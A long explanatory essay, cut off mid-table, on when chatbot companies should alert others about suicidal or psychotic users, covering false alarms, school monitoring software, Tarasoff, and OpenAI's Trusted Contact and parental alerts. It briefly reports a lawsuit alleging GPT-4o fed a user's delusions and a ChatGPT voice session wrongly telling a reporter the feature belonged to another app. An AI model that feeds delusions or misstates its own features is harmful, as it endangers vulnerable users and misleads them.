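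False alarms do more harm when a safety response replaces the help a person came for. In *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most described the experience positively, but some found it upsetting when a chatbot's safety rules interrupted a conversation at a vulnerable moment. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that a chatbot should include a helpline number in a caring reply instead of sending the number alone.

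False alarms can also make people confide less, including people who have never received one. There is better evidence for this in medicine than in chatbots. In an experiment with 562 American adolescents, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played recordings of an appointment in which the doctor promised confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. After hearing either promise, 46.5% were willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no mention of confidentiality. Of those who heard the promise without exceptions, 72% said they would return for another visit, compared with 62% of those who heard about the exceptions. The adolescents were imagining a visit, and may have behaved differently at a real one.

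Alerts may deter people from disclosing suicidal plans, and this harm is easy to leave out of the threshold calculation because it is spread over everyone who hears that alerts exist. If the news led one in 20 of the 1.35 million people who write about suicidal plans each week to stop doing so, the chatbot would lose the chance to help 67,500 people. Sophie Rottenberg told only ChatGPT that she was suicidal. A policy of telling others might have brought her help, or it might have led her to tell nobody at all.

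When people review conversations for safety, users lose privacy in a way that many may not expect. The opening of a Pulitzer Center investigation introduces a woman called Sarah who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. People can also read ChatGPT conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contained sensitive personal information. Users who learn of either practice have reason to be careful about what they type.

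With the imaginary monitor, reviewers would each week read the conversations of 900,000 people who were not in danger. The company could reduce the intrusion by hiding names, showing reviewers only the messages they need and recording who opened each conversation. These steps would not reduce the harm from alerting someone outside the company, which can include a police visit or a forced hospital stay.

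### False alarms in schools

For years, American schools have used software to look for signs of danger in students' writing, so some of the few false-alarm rates measured in real use come from them. Gaggle, one of the largest such companies, scans what students write and store in their school accounts. Its staff check what the software flags before alerting a school.

In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which had received more than 1,200 alerts from Gaggle's software over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms triggered by homework. The software once flagged photography students' work as nudity, and the students had to show copies of the pictures to clear themselves. The district later changed the settings to reduce such mistakes.

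Roughly one alert in three was therefore worth following up, much better than the 8% in the ChatGPT example. But the comparison favours Gaggle because its staff had already removed some false alarms, and its alerts covered many kinds of trouble, most of them more common than a suicide attempt. School officials decided which alerts were "non-issues", and they could have dismissed a student who was really in danger. The records contain no count of the students Gaggle missed, so they cannot show its sensitivity.

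GoGuardian, another company, makes software that filters and monitors what students look at online, and a separate product that alerts schools to suicide risk. For its 2023 project *Red Flag Machine*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined records of pages that the filtering software had flagged. They included college application sites, counselling and therapy sites, and pages about health and history. These examples show that the filter wrongly flagged pages where students could seek help, but they do not give an error rate for the suicide alerts.

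Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found little research on the accuracy of software that monitors students for suicide risk (*Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, 2023). But school staff told them about students at imminent risk whom the software had identified and the school's other methods would probably have missed. These examples matter when weighing the benefit of alerts, but without a count of all the alerts, nobody can work out how many false alarms there were for each such student.

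Students also change what they write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, 58% of students whose schools used monitoring software agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew they were being watched online. The question did not ask specifically about distress, so some students may have had other subjects in mind. Still, students who censor themselves on other subjects will probably also avoid writing about despair, and the software will then miss it.

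### Four people a monitor might flag

False alarms are most likely for people whose ordinary lives involve death, hearing voices or extreme feelings. In each of these invented cases, what the person writes also has a more worrying explanation.

| What the user writes | Ordinary explanation | Worrying explanation | What the chatbot could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for help with a character's farewell letter. | The plot requires it. | The letter is the novelist's own. | What happens in the next chapter? |
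| A widower says his wife spoke to him last night and that he wants to be with her. | He is grieving. | He intends to die. | Does wanting to be with her include thoughts of ending your life? |
| A woman says God has told her to give up her job. | Her faith is guiding a decision she has considered for months. | She is becoming manic or psychotic. | How have you been sleeping, and what do people at your church think? |
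| A man says that after one more meeting he'll need a coffin. | He is bored. | He is testing whether anyone will take him seriously. | That bad? Are you joking, or is it getting to you? |

People writing fiction could account for all of the imaginary monitor's false alarms. If one in 1,000 users writes fiction about suicide in a given week, that is 900,000 people, as many as the monitor would wrongly flag at 99.9% specificity. Exempting fiction would remove these false alarms, but anyone in danger could then avoid detection by saying they were writing a story. The chatbot can instead help with the writing and look for details that match what the writer has said about their own life. If a character has the writer's job, debts and daughter, the chatbot should gently ask the writer about it.

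Hearing a dead wife's voice is common in grief, though hearing voices would be a sign of psychosis in many other contexts. For *The hallucinations of widowhood*, Rees (1971) interviewed 293 widowed people in Wales. Almost half had sensed, seen, heard or felt their dead husband or wife, and most of them had told nobody. A monitor that flagged all such experiences as psychosis would mislabel a large share of mourners and might discourage them from mentioning the experiences again. The widower's wish to be with his wife, however, could mean either a belief in heaven or an intention to die, so asking him directly is justified even if most people who say this are safe.

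The woman's message is harder to judge because the content of a religious belief cannot show whether she is ill. The definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that others in the person's culture share, and the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has described American evangelical churches whose members learn to recognise God speaking to them. A chatbot cannot check with her congregation whether her belief is normal there, but it can ask her about sleep, spending and how quickly she made the decision. Her answers are useful without any judgement about her faith. The case for concern becomes much stronger if she has slept two hours a night all week and feels wonderful, and weaker if she has been discussing the decision with her husband and her pastor since spring.

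If the chatbot answered the joke with only a helpline number, the response would probably seem absurd, and the man might make fewer jokes to it, including half-serious ones. Asking a short question in the same tone has almost no downside. If his reply shows that he was only joking about the meeting, the chatbot can help him write his excuse for leaving early.

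## When telling someone else is justified

After a reviewer has ruled out the novelists and the jokers, some flagged users will still seem to be in real danger. The company can leave the matter between the user and the chatbot, or it can send an outside alert. An argument for sending one needs five premises:

1. There are good grounds to expect serious harm.
2. Telling this recipient would reduce that harm.
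3. No less intrusive step would do.
4. The user agreed beforehand, cannot now decide, or endangers someone else.
5. The practice of sending alerts does not deter so many people from confiding that it does more harm than good overall.

If all five premises are true, the company is justified in sending the alert. Whether it has a duty to send it is a separate question, which American courts have already faced with therapists. A reviewer can check most of the premises by looking at one user's case. But deterrence depends on how everyone who hears about the alerts reacts, so the company has to consider it when writing its policy.

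### Likely harm and a helpful recipient

A chatbot company may rarely have good grounds to expect harm. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab points out that professionals assess a threat using the person's psychiatric history, criminal history and access to weapons, and that a company knows almost none of this. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, police knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. When serious harm is rare, even a very accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms.

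But some statements are alarming without any history. If a user says they intend to kill themselves tonight and repeats it when the chatbot asks, most relatives would act without consulting a medical record. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor who wants AI companies to have a limited duty to act, concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence. Most American states nevertheless expect or allow therapists to act on serious threats. This reasoning covers only clear cases, so it would not apply to Rosa's two weeks of grant-writing, although Imran would be right to worry about her.

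Even when the danger is real, the person alerted may be unable to help, or may be part of the problem. A participant in *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* had many friends whose parents brushed them aside when they disclosed suicidal thoughts. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. One respondent feared that going into hospital would leave their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, without care. An alert that led to a hospital stay might protect the respondent but endanger the husband.

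A company usually knows even less about the person it would alert than about the user. The best solution is to let users choose that person in advance, as OpenAI's trusted contact feature does, because they know which of their relatives would be kind. If a user has chosen nobody, the chatbot can ask who they would want to hear from.

### Trying gentler steps first

A chatbot can ask about the danger, offer a helpline and keep talking. It can also help the user write to a friend, which brings in an outside observer while leaving the user in control. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, where 1 means no association). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting anyone.

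These answers relied on memory, and people with close friends may mention those friends more often, which would prompt a chatbot to suggest talking to them. Still, a company can't claim to have tried the gentler steps if its chatbot has only repeated a helpline number. Chatbots in the tests by Nepal and colleagues rarely asked what was stopping the user from getting help.

Under this premise, a gentle step counts only if it is likely to work in the time available. The premise therefore doesn't rule out every alert, even if there is always one more gentle step to try. When a user intends to act within the hour and has refused every suggestion, very little time is left.

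Suspending a suicidal user's account could be worse for them than alerting someone, though it may seem gentler because nobody else learns anything. The user can no longer confide in the chatbot and may have nobody else to confide in. The company also can no longer see whether the danger is growing.

### Consent and the ability to decide

Telling someone without the user's consent is simplest to justify when the user may hurt another person, since the user has no right to decide alone whether that person gets hurt. It is also fairly simple to justify when the user agreed to it in advance. While Rosa is well, she could ask the company to contact Imran if she stops sleeping and starts making grand plans. She may object when she is manic, but she made the earlier decision with insight into her illness.

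She might also change her mind for a good reason, such as a quarrel with Imran. The company could make her withdrawal take effect after a few days, so that she couldn't cancel the agreement during an episode, but the same delay would harm someone whose chosen contact had become abusive. No rule handles both cases well, so a reviewer would need to ask why the user wanted the change.

Establishing that a user cannot decide is much harder. Having suicidal thoughts does not by itself make someone incapable of deciding whom to tell, and a company has no way to examine the user. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) note in *Non-disclosing youth* that psychologists in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom generally have no legal duty to report a young client's suicide risk to others. The exception is an immediate and specific risk that only a report can avert. If professionals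 who have met the client can usually keep the matter private, a company that has only read messages should need at least as strong a reason to tell someone.

Parents make many decisions for children, but teenagers can often make some of their own. McGillivray and colleagues let 16- and 17-year-olds join their study without parental consent if a test showed they understood what they were agreeing to. A company could use a similar test when a teenager chooses a contact, but passing it on an ordinary day would not show that the teenager could make a sound decision during a crisis.

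### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 the British charity Samaritans, which runs a helpline for people in distress, released a free Twitter tool called Samaritans Radar. Any Twitter user could sign up to monitor the accounts they followed. Samaritans should have sought consent from the people being monitored, but it sought consent only from the followers who signed up. The tool searched posts for words and phrases that suggested someone was struggling, and emailed the follower a copy of any worrying post with advice on how to offer support.

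The tool scanned people's posts without their knowledge or consent. Paul Bernal, a legal scholar writing for Inforrm (2014), pointed out that Samaritans sought consent only from the follower, and that people on Twitter generally can't control who follows them. Critics, including people with mental health problems, warned that users would censor themselves and that bullies could use the alerts to find out when someone was vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the tool on 7 November, nine days after launching it, and later apologised, closed it permanently and deleted its data.

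Some people would have welcomed such alerts. HuffPost UK's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar* describes Ant Meads, a man with depression who sometimes used Twitter to call for help and wanted a system that would tell his friends when his mood fell. The article argues that the reaction would have been very different if people like Meads had controlled the tool.

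The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Radar searched public posts for keywords, and its alerts could reach a follower the writer hardly knew. A chatbot company can use better detection, have a person review each case and contact someone the user has chosen. But chatbot users write in private, so they have even more reason to expect the company to ask them before it alerts anyone. The company should send alerts only with the user's consent, even if a parent or friend wants to receive them.

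### What people expect to happen to their words

Samaritans had reasoned that public posts were fair to scan. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, explains why many people disagreed. It holds that privacy means information flows as people expect in the setting where it was shared. When Rosa tells Imran that she has not slept, she is not necessarily giving him permission to tell her employer. Her privacy depends on who passes on the fact, who receives it and on what terms, even if several people already know it.

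The theory describes any flow of information using five features. For an alert about Rosa, they would be:

| Feature | In Rosa's case |
|---|---|
| Type of information | Her messages about not sleeping |
| Subject | Rosa |
| Sender | The chatbot company |
| Recipient | Imran |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes) | Only if she agreed in advance |

Changing one feature of an acceptable alert, such as who receives it, can turn it into a betrayal. Rosa might be grateful if the company told Imran but horrified if it told her employer.

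One difficulty for the theory is that people have few settled expectations about a new technology. A company could try to create expectations that suit it by adding a sentence to its terms of service, but few people read those, so the sentence would hardly change what they expect. Cox reports that the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies can see whole conversations, though not usernames, and one person who works with these conversations did not think users knew that. A company that wants users to expect alerts has to tell them clearly, preferably before they confide anything.

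Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested the theory on 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which a company, hospital or other organisation received their conversations, and rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone had asked for consent. The table shows how some of these changes affected the ratings.

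| Change to the scenario | Change in rating | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| Nobody told the user, instead of asking for consent | −4.15 | Yes |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.03 | Yes |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | Yes |
| Purpose was to assess mental health, instead of to improve the service | −0.95 | No |
| User told about the collection, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 | No |
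| Recipient was a government agency, instead of a hospital | −0.23 | No |

Participants mostly considered the sharing inappropriate, with an average rating of 37.6, and no single change made much difference. They seemed to mind not knowing about the collection most. They rated being told about it about as highly as being asked for consent.

The survey supports clear notice, but it can't show what users think of outside alerts, because none of its scenarios involved an emergency or had a friend or relative as the recipient. Someone who objects to a hospital collecting their chats might still want their sister to be told if they were about to die. An alert also has to identify the person in danger, so a company cannot make it more acceptable by removing names.

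### Whether people hold back

Many young people keep quiet because they fear that a professional will tell someone. McGillivray and colleagues surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who, in the previous year, had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Of those who answered the question, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. The most common reason, given by 133 of these 191 people, was worry that what they said would not stay confidential. In the whole sample, 66.3% said an assurance of confidentiality would make them more likely to tell.

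The participants chose their reasons from a list, which may have suggested worries they would not have raised themselves. Most were female and the median age was 17, so the figures may not apply to older men. But American research has had similar results. In the study of suicide screening, teenagers held back partly because they didn't know what doctors had to tell their parents. *Confidentiality in health care*, a survey of 1,295 high school students, found that 25% would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out.

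Resistance to intervention may matter less than other reasons for silence. Spears, Shin and Cha (2025), in *Characterizing Silence*, asked 154 American teenagers why they had hidden suicidal thoughts or behaviour from someone close to them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the teenagers rated wanting to manage alone at 2.64, fear of a bad reaction at 2.41 and resistance to intervention at 1.49. A promise of confidentiality would give someone who wants to manage alone little reason to speak.

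Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, found that 75% of 100 teenagers in psychiatric hospital had told someone about their suicidal thoughts. The percentage is probably lower in the wider population, because telling someone is one way teenagers reach hospital.

Among the adults surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62.4% used AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry another person, while 21.3% feared what would happen if they told a professional. Alerting someone else would create the burden or worry that the larger group was trying to avoid. Most of the adults surveyed were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so they had often turned to a chatbot even though professional help was available.

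The same survey asked how a chatbot should respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. Participants ranked six replies. Immediately connecting the user to a person came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%. The researchers calculated a score by comparing the average ranks of the three replies that offered resources or a person with those of the three that continued the conversation. A positive score means a preference for resources or a person.

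| Participants | Preference score |
|---|---:|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Some suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

The people most likely to need an alert were therefore the least enthusiastic about outside help, though on average they were neutral. They were also judging an offer to connect them to someone, and many would probably be less happy with a message sent to their mother without their knowledge.

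An alert telling a parent about a teenager's suicidal thoughts might also reveal that the teenager had been using a chatbot. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked chatbots for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody that they did so.

None of these studies measured what happens when a chatbot company starts sending alerts. This matters because a company would send alerts about few people but could deter many from confiding. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a chatbot about suicidal plans and the company sends alerts about ten of them. In the earlier example, an alert with a 42% chance of being needed was worth 130 units on average, so ten are worth 1,300. If each person who stops confiding loses help worth 20 units, the policy does more harm than good once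 more than 65 of the 1,000 stop, even if each of the ten alerts is justified on its own.

How many people stop also depends on what they believed before. In an experiment by Ford, Millstein and colleagues (*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*), teenagers were less willing to return to a doctor who explained the exceptions to confidentiality than to one who promised it absolutely. But 62% of those who heard the exceptions were willing to return, compared with 53% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. Explaining the exceptions may therefore have been better than saying nothing, but each group had fewer than 200 teenagers, so the nine-point difference could be due to chance.

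Chatbot users are probably closer to the group that heard nothing. Tran and colleagues found that, on average, participants did not believe their chats would stay private. A company that explains exactly when it would contact someone and keeps those occasions rare might reassure some users as well as deter others. It should measure both effects, for instance by introducing the policy in some places first and comparing how often people there and elsewhere mention suicidal thoughts.

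### The therapist's duty to protect

An American court weighed confidentiality against danger in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They told the campus police that he needed to be confined. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. The doctors had alerted the police, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

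Tarasoff's parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim. The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone the therapist can reasonably identify. Depending on the case, reasonable care could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Under the current version, therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

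States have since taken different approaches, which Lior counts as follows.

| Approach | States |
|---|---:|
| Therapists must warn or protect | 29 |
| Therapists may disclose a threat but don't have to | 17 |
| No such duty in any form | 4 |

The conditions that trigger the duty also vary. *The physician's unique role in preventing violence* explains that the patient must generally have named a specific victim or have a history of violence, and there must be strong reason to expect future violence. In most states, a health worker can meet the duty by telling the authorities, warning the victim or having the patient admitted to hospital.

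*Tarasoff* concerns danger to other people, so it offers little direct guidance about a suicidal user. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, quoted in the same article, doctors should take reasonable precautions when a patient threatens to seriously injure themselves or someone else and will probably carry out the threat.

### Whether a chatbot company has the same duty

A chatbot company has no licence to practise, has never examined the user and has not agreed to treat them. It also handles far more conversations than any therapist. Lior thinks the company could still have a duty to act, because the reasoning in *Tarasoff* depends partly on knowledge. In Fortune (2026), Lior argues that the law may require people to act if they have special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it, even if only by warning the victim or the authorities.

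Lior's proposal is narrow and would start with conversations that automated systems have already flagged. It might extend to self-harm, perhaps with an emergency contact whom adult users name in advance. A court would then decide whether the company had taken reasonable care after the warning signs appeared, without first having to settle whether the chatbot was a defective product.

Lior also argues that a duty to disclose is easier to justify for chatbot users because they have weaker legal rights to confidentiality than patients. This is less convincing than the argument from knowledge. People with weak legal protection may still expect privacy, and they can feel betrayed by an alert even when it is legal. In the study by Tran and colleagues, 82% of participants considered chatbot conversations sensitive.

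Stronger confidentiality for chatbot users would not necessarily rule out alerts. OpenAI's founder has compared conversations with chatbots to conversations with therapists, which are legally protected. The law professor Ryan Calo replied that such confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). A company that wants this protection for its chatbot would have a hard time arguing that the exceptions for therapists should not apply.

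Eugene Volokh, a law professor who is sceptical of *Tarasoff* itself, worries about how far the duty would extend. In *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he notes that people normally have no duty to prevent harm by their friends or adult relatives, and that *Tarasoff* went well beyond this rule. If an app must report its users, a car might have to report a driver who seems drunk. A legislature could limit the duty to conversational AI, but it would need to explain why cars that detect drunk driving should be exempt, when drunk driving is often easier to recognise than suicidal intent.

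Diab objects that a legal duty would encourage companies to report too much, because they could be liable for missing a threat but probably not for making a needless report. Canadian law already requires banks to report suspicious transactions and doctors to report suspected child abuse, but Diab argues that a chatbot company must interpret language and predict behaviour with far less information than banks or doctors do. An independent agency could filter the reports, as one does for banks, but companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations. Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with police and health professionals.

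A legal duty to report users could also create a constitutional problem in the United States. The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) quotes Yahoo's security chief, Zadig, who warns that companies forced to report users might become agents of the government. Their investigations could then count as unreasonable searches, which might make the warnings companies already give harder to use.

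The duty is easiest to defend when a user threatens someone the company can identify. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and that he then harassed her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of the complaint. A company that knew a user was threatening a named person could warn that person without diagnosing the user. Most suicidal users present a harder case, because the company would have to break the confidence of the person in danger.

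### Staying silent is also a choice

A company that detects danger and tells nobody has also made a decision, and someone may die because of it. The complaint in *Gavalas v. Google*, which Lior describes, alleges that Jonathan Gavalas's account received 38 flags for sensitive content in the five weeks before he took his own life. Google allegedly never restricted or suspended the account, even after he uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying. If that is accurate, it is hard to describe Google as a bystander, because it had built both the chatbot he was talking to and the system that flagged him.

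The usual argument for staying silent is that failing to prevent harm is less serious than causing it. Volokh accepts that this distinction weakens when someone has contributed to the danger, for example by lending a car to a reckless driver. If a chatbot encouraged a delusion or discouraged a user from talking to their family, its maker has a stronger obligation to act than a company whose chatbot responded well.

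A duty that applies only when a company knows of a risk could also reward companies for not looking. A company that never scanned for suicidal messages could say it had no warning. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence now that the risks are well known, but legislation requiring reasonable monitoring would be safer than relying on the courts.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes lowering the threshold for companies to report users to the police, but wants companies to publish the standards they use to decide and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities each year. Outsiders could then judge a company by whether it followed a reasonable process, rather than by what it should have done in hindsight.

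When a reviewer believes that a user is in serious danger but decides against an alert, they could likewise record which premise failed and what the company did instead. If the user's only known contact is a violent father, there is good reason not to call him, but the chatbot could still ask whether there is an aunt, a teacher or a neighbour the user would rather talk to.

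## Alerts to a chosen contact or a parent

Adults who use ChatGPT can choose one person in advance for OpenAI to contact in a crisis. Teenagers have less choice because their alerts go to a parent whose account is linked to theirs. OpenAI has published no figures on how often either feature works, so the evidence consists of the company's rules, a reporter's attempt to find the adult feature and outside tests of the parental one.

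### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. The process has six steps:

1. The user names one person aged at least 18 (19 in South Korea) in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. A monitor looks for messages about suicide that suggest serious danger.
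4. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, ideally within an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message.

The contact never sees the conversation. The sample message on OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says only that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be serious, and asks the contact to reach out. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* recommends asking the user calmly and directly whether they are thinking of ending their life. If the contact gets no answer, it recommends trying another route, such as someone else who could check on the user, and calling the emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

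The warning in step 4 protects the user's privacy. OpenAI says that if ChatGPT has not shown the warning, no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will not be alerted. The warning also gives the user a chance to call the contact first, which would probably go better than a message from a company. But a user who dreads that call could instead remove the contact, and OpenAI does not explain whether that would stop the alert.

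An hour may be too long for someone in immediate danger, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

The scope also seems to have narrowed. In May OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page now mentions only suicide. If reviewers follow the newer wording, they may not send an alert about someone who injures themselves without wanting to die.

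### Few people may know about it

In September 2026, NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee found that ChatGPT had never mentioned Trusted Contact to her, her editor or several other users they asked. ChatGPT also did not mention the feature when a colleague then set up a new account. When the colleague asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. It found the feature only after Chatterjee insisted that it was part of ChatGPT.

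OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone whose typed messages show suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That is a bad time to set it up, because the person must find the settings and then wait for someone else to accept. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, tried the setup and found it simple, but thought it might be harder to follow if she were very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that offering the feature to all users before an emergency would be ideal.

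OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no number. Uptake matters as much as accurate detection. If one in 50 of the roughly 1.35 million users who write about suicidal plans each week had chosen a contact, even a perfect monitor could lead to alerts for only 27,000 of them.

The people who sign up for alerts may also be those who need them least. In focus groups that Whiteside and her colleagues ran, people who already belonged to peer support groups wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might never have named anyone.

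### Deciding in advance

Trusted Contact is a good way to get consent in advance because the user picks the recipient, can learn what the message will contain and can change their mind.

Psychiatry has a more developed version of the same idea. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well records what should happen if they become too ill to decide, such as which treatments they would accept and whom staff should call. A joint crisis plan is similar, but the patient writes it with the clinical team.

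Trials of these documents have had mixed results. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 569 people with psychosis in England to make a joint crisis plan or receive their usual care. Over the next 18 months, 18% of those offered a plan had a compulsory hospital admission, compared with 20% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a French trial by Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), trained workers who had themselves experienced mental illness helped patients write directives. Over a year, 27% of these patients had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. De Jong, Kamperman and colleagues (2016) pooled trials with 1,102 patients and found that these documents lowered the risk of compulsory admission by 23%.

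These results support planning ahead, but they are limited evidence of whether Trusted Contact works. The trials counted compulsory admissions, not suicides. The patients also had help from someone who discussed their past crises with them, and the French results suggest that this help may matter. A ChatGPT user enters the contact's name and email address without such help. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* encourages users to talk to the contact first and agree on what kind of check-in would help. That conversation gives the user something closer to a crisis plan, but the feature works the same way without it.

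### Choosing the triggers as well as the person

A directive can also list the signs that someone is becoming ill. Rosa could write that Imran should step in if she sleeps less than four hours for two nights running or talks about resigning. Trusted Contact does not let her choose such a trigger. If she named Imran in January and became severely manic in March, it would not alert him unless she mentioned suicide. It would also send no alert about a user with psychosis who describes secret messages but never talks about dying.

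Allowing users to choose their own triggers would also reduce the problem of false alarms. Suppose a monitor for mania has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If it scanned everyone, at OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.07%, about 6% of its flags would be right. Now suppose that only people with bipolar disorder have asked for these alerts, and that 1% of them enter an episode in a given week. Then about 48% of the flags would be right:

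(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ [(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 0.99)] = 0.48

The real figure would probably be lower, because people with bipolar disorder also have late nights and exciting plans when they are well, and the monitor might flag these as illness. Even so, a wrong alert would go to someone who had asked for alerts and accepted that some would be wrong.

### When the arrangement breaks down

Rosa might name Imran as her contact while well and remove him once she is manic. People can guard against this kind of reversal with a self-binding directive, an advance directive that asks others to follow the plan even if the person who made it objects while ill. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 565 people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom, 82% of whom endorsed the idea. Many explained that their thinking became distorted during an episode. The survey suggests that some users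 would welcome a contact they could not remove on impulse, although it did not ask about chatbots, and people who answer a survey about bipolar disorder may have more insight than others with the condition.

Trusted Contact has no such option. The user can remove the contact at any time, and OpenAI then sends the contact a brief notice. If Imran had discussed the role with Rosa, the notice alone might prompt him to knock on her door. But someone who has left a violent partner may need to remove that partner quietly, and the notice could provoke him. OpenAI could let users decide during set-up whether the contact is told about a removal, since users know better than the company which of these dangers is more likely.

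To correct a contact's phone number, the user must remove the contact and invite them again. The feature stays off until the contact accepts.

The chosen person can also become part of a delusion. Suppose Rosa comes to believe that Imran is passing her ideas to a rival. When ChatGPT warns her that OpenAI may notify him, the warning will look to her like proof. A reviewer who reads the conversation could see the problem, but each account has only one contact, so the reviewer can only alert Imran or nobody. A directive can name a second person and list people whom staff should not call, and Trusted Contact could allow the same.

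Some users have no relative or close friend to name, as OpenAI suggests. The launch post also mentions caregivers, so a support worker who agreed to the role might qualify. Users with no contact at all get only the helplines ChatGPT already shows. OpenAI could ask a crisis service to act as the contact for those who want one, though the service would need enough staff to make the calls.

### How parental alerts work

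OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, and its *Introducing parental controls* presented the alerts as a way for parents to learn that something may be seriously wrong. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the current rules. Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the other must accept. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, but it can take a few hours before OpenAI can send any.

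| What leads to an alert | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Serious concern about self-harm | A trained reviewer must confirm it. |
| Possible disordered eating that could affect health | A trained reviewer must confirm it, and it must appear in ordinary chats. |
| Permanent closure of the account over violence | The review process may differ. |
| A conversation ended, or an account suspended for a time, over violence | OpenAI is still introducing these alerts. |

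The alert names the type of concern and may include advice, but it never includes messages from the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in August, announced the alerts about eating disorders as part of a new set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. These alerts went live on 10 September. Neither the parental alerts nor Trusted Contact covers psychosis or mania, although parents are often well placed to act on both.

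Parents who have not linked an account receive no alerts. In August the Youth AI Safety Institute, which later tested the alerts, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many families had linked accounts, how quickly alerts arrived or how often they failed (*What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*).

### The October 2026 tests

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published three sets of tests on 7 October 2026. The figure in the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) is correct, but it covers only one set. The complete results are in the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

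| Test | Linked accounts | What testers sent | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---:|
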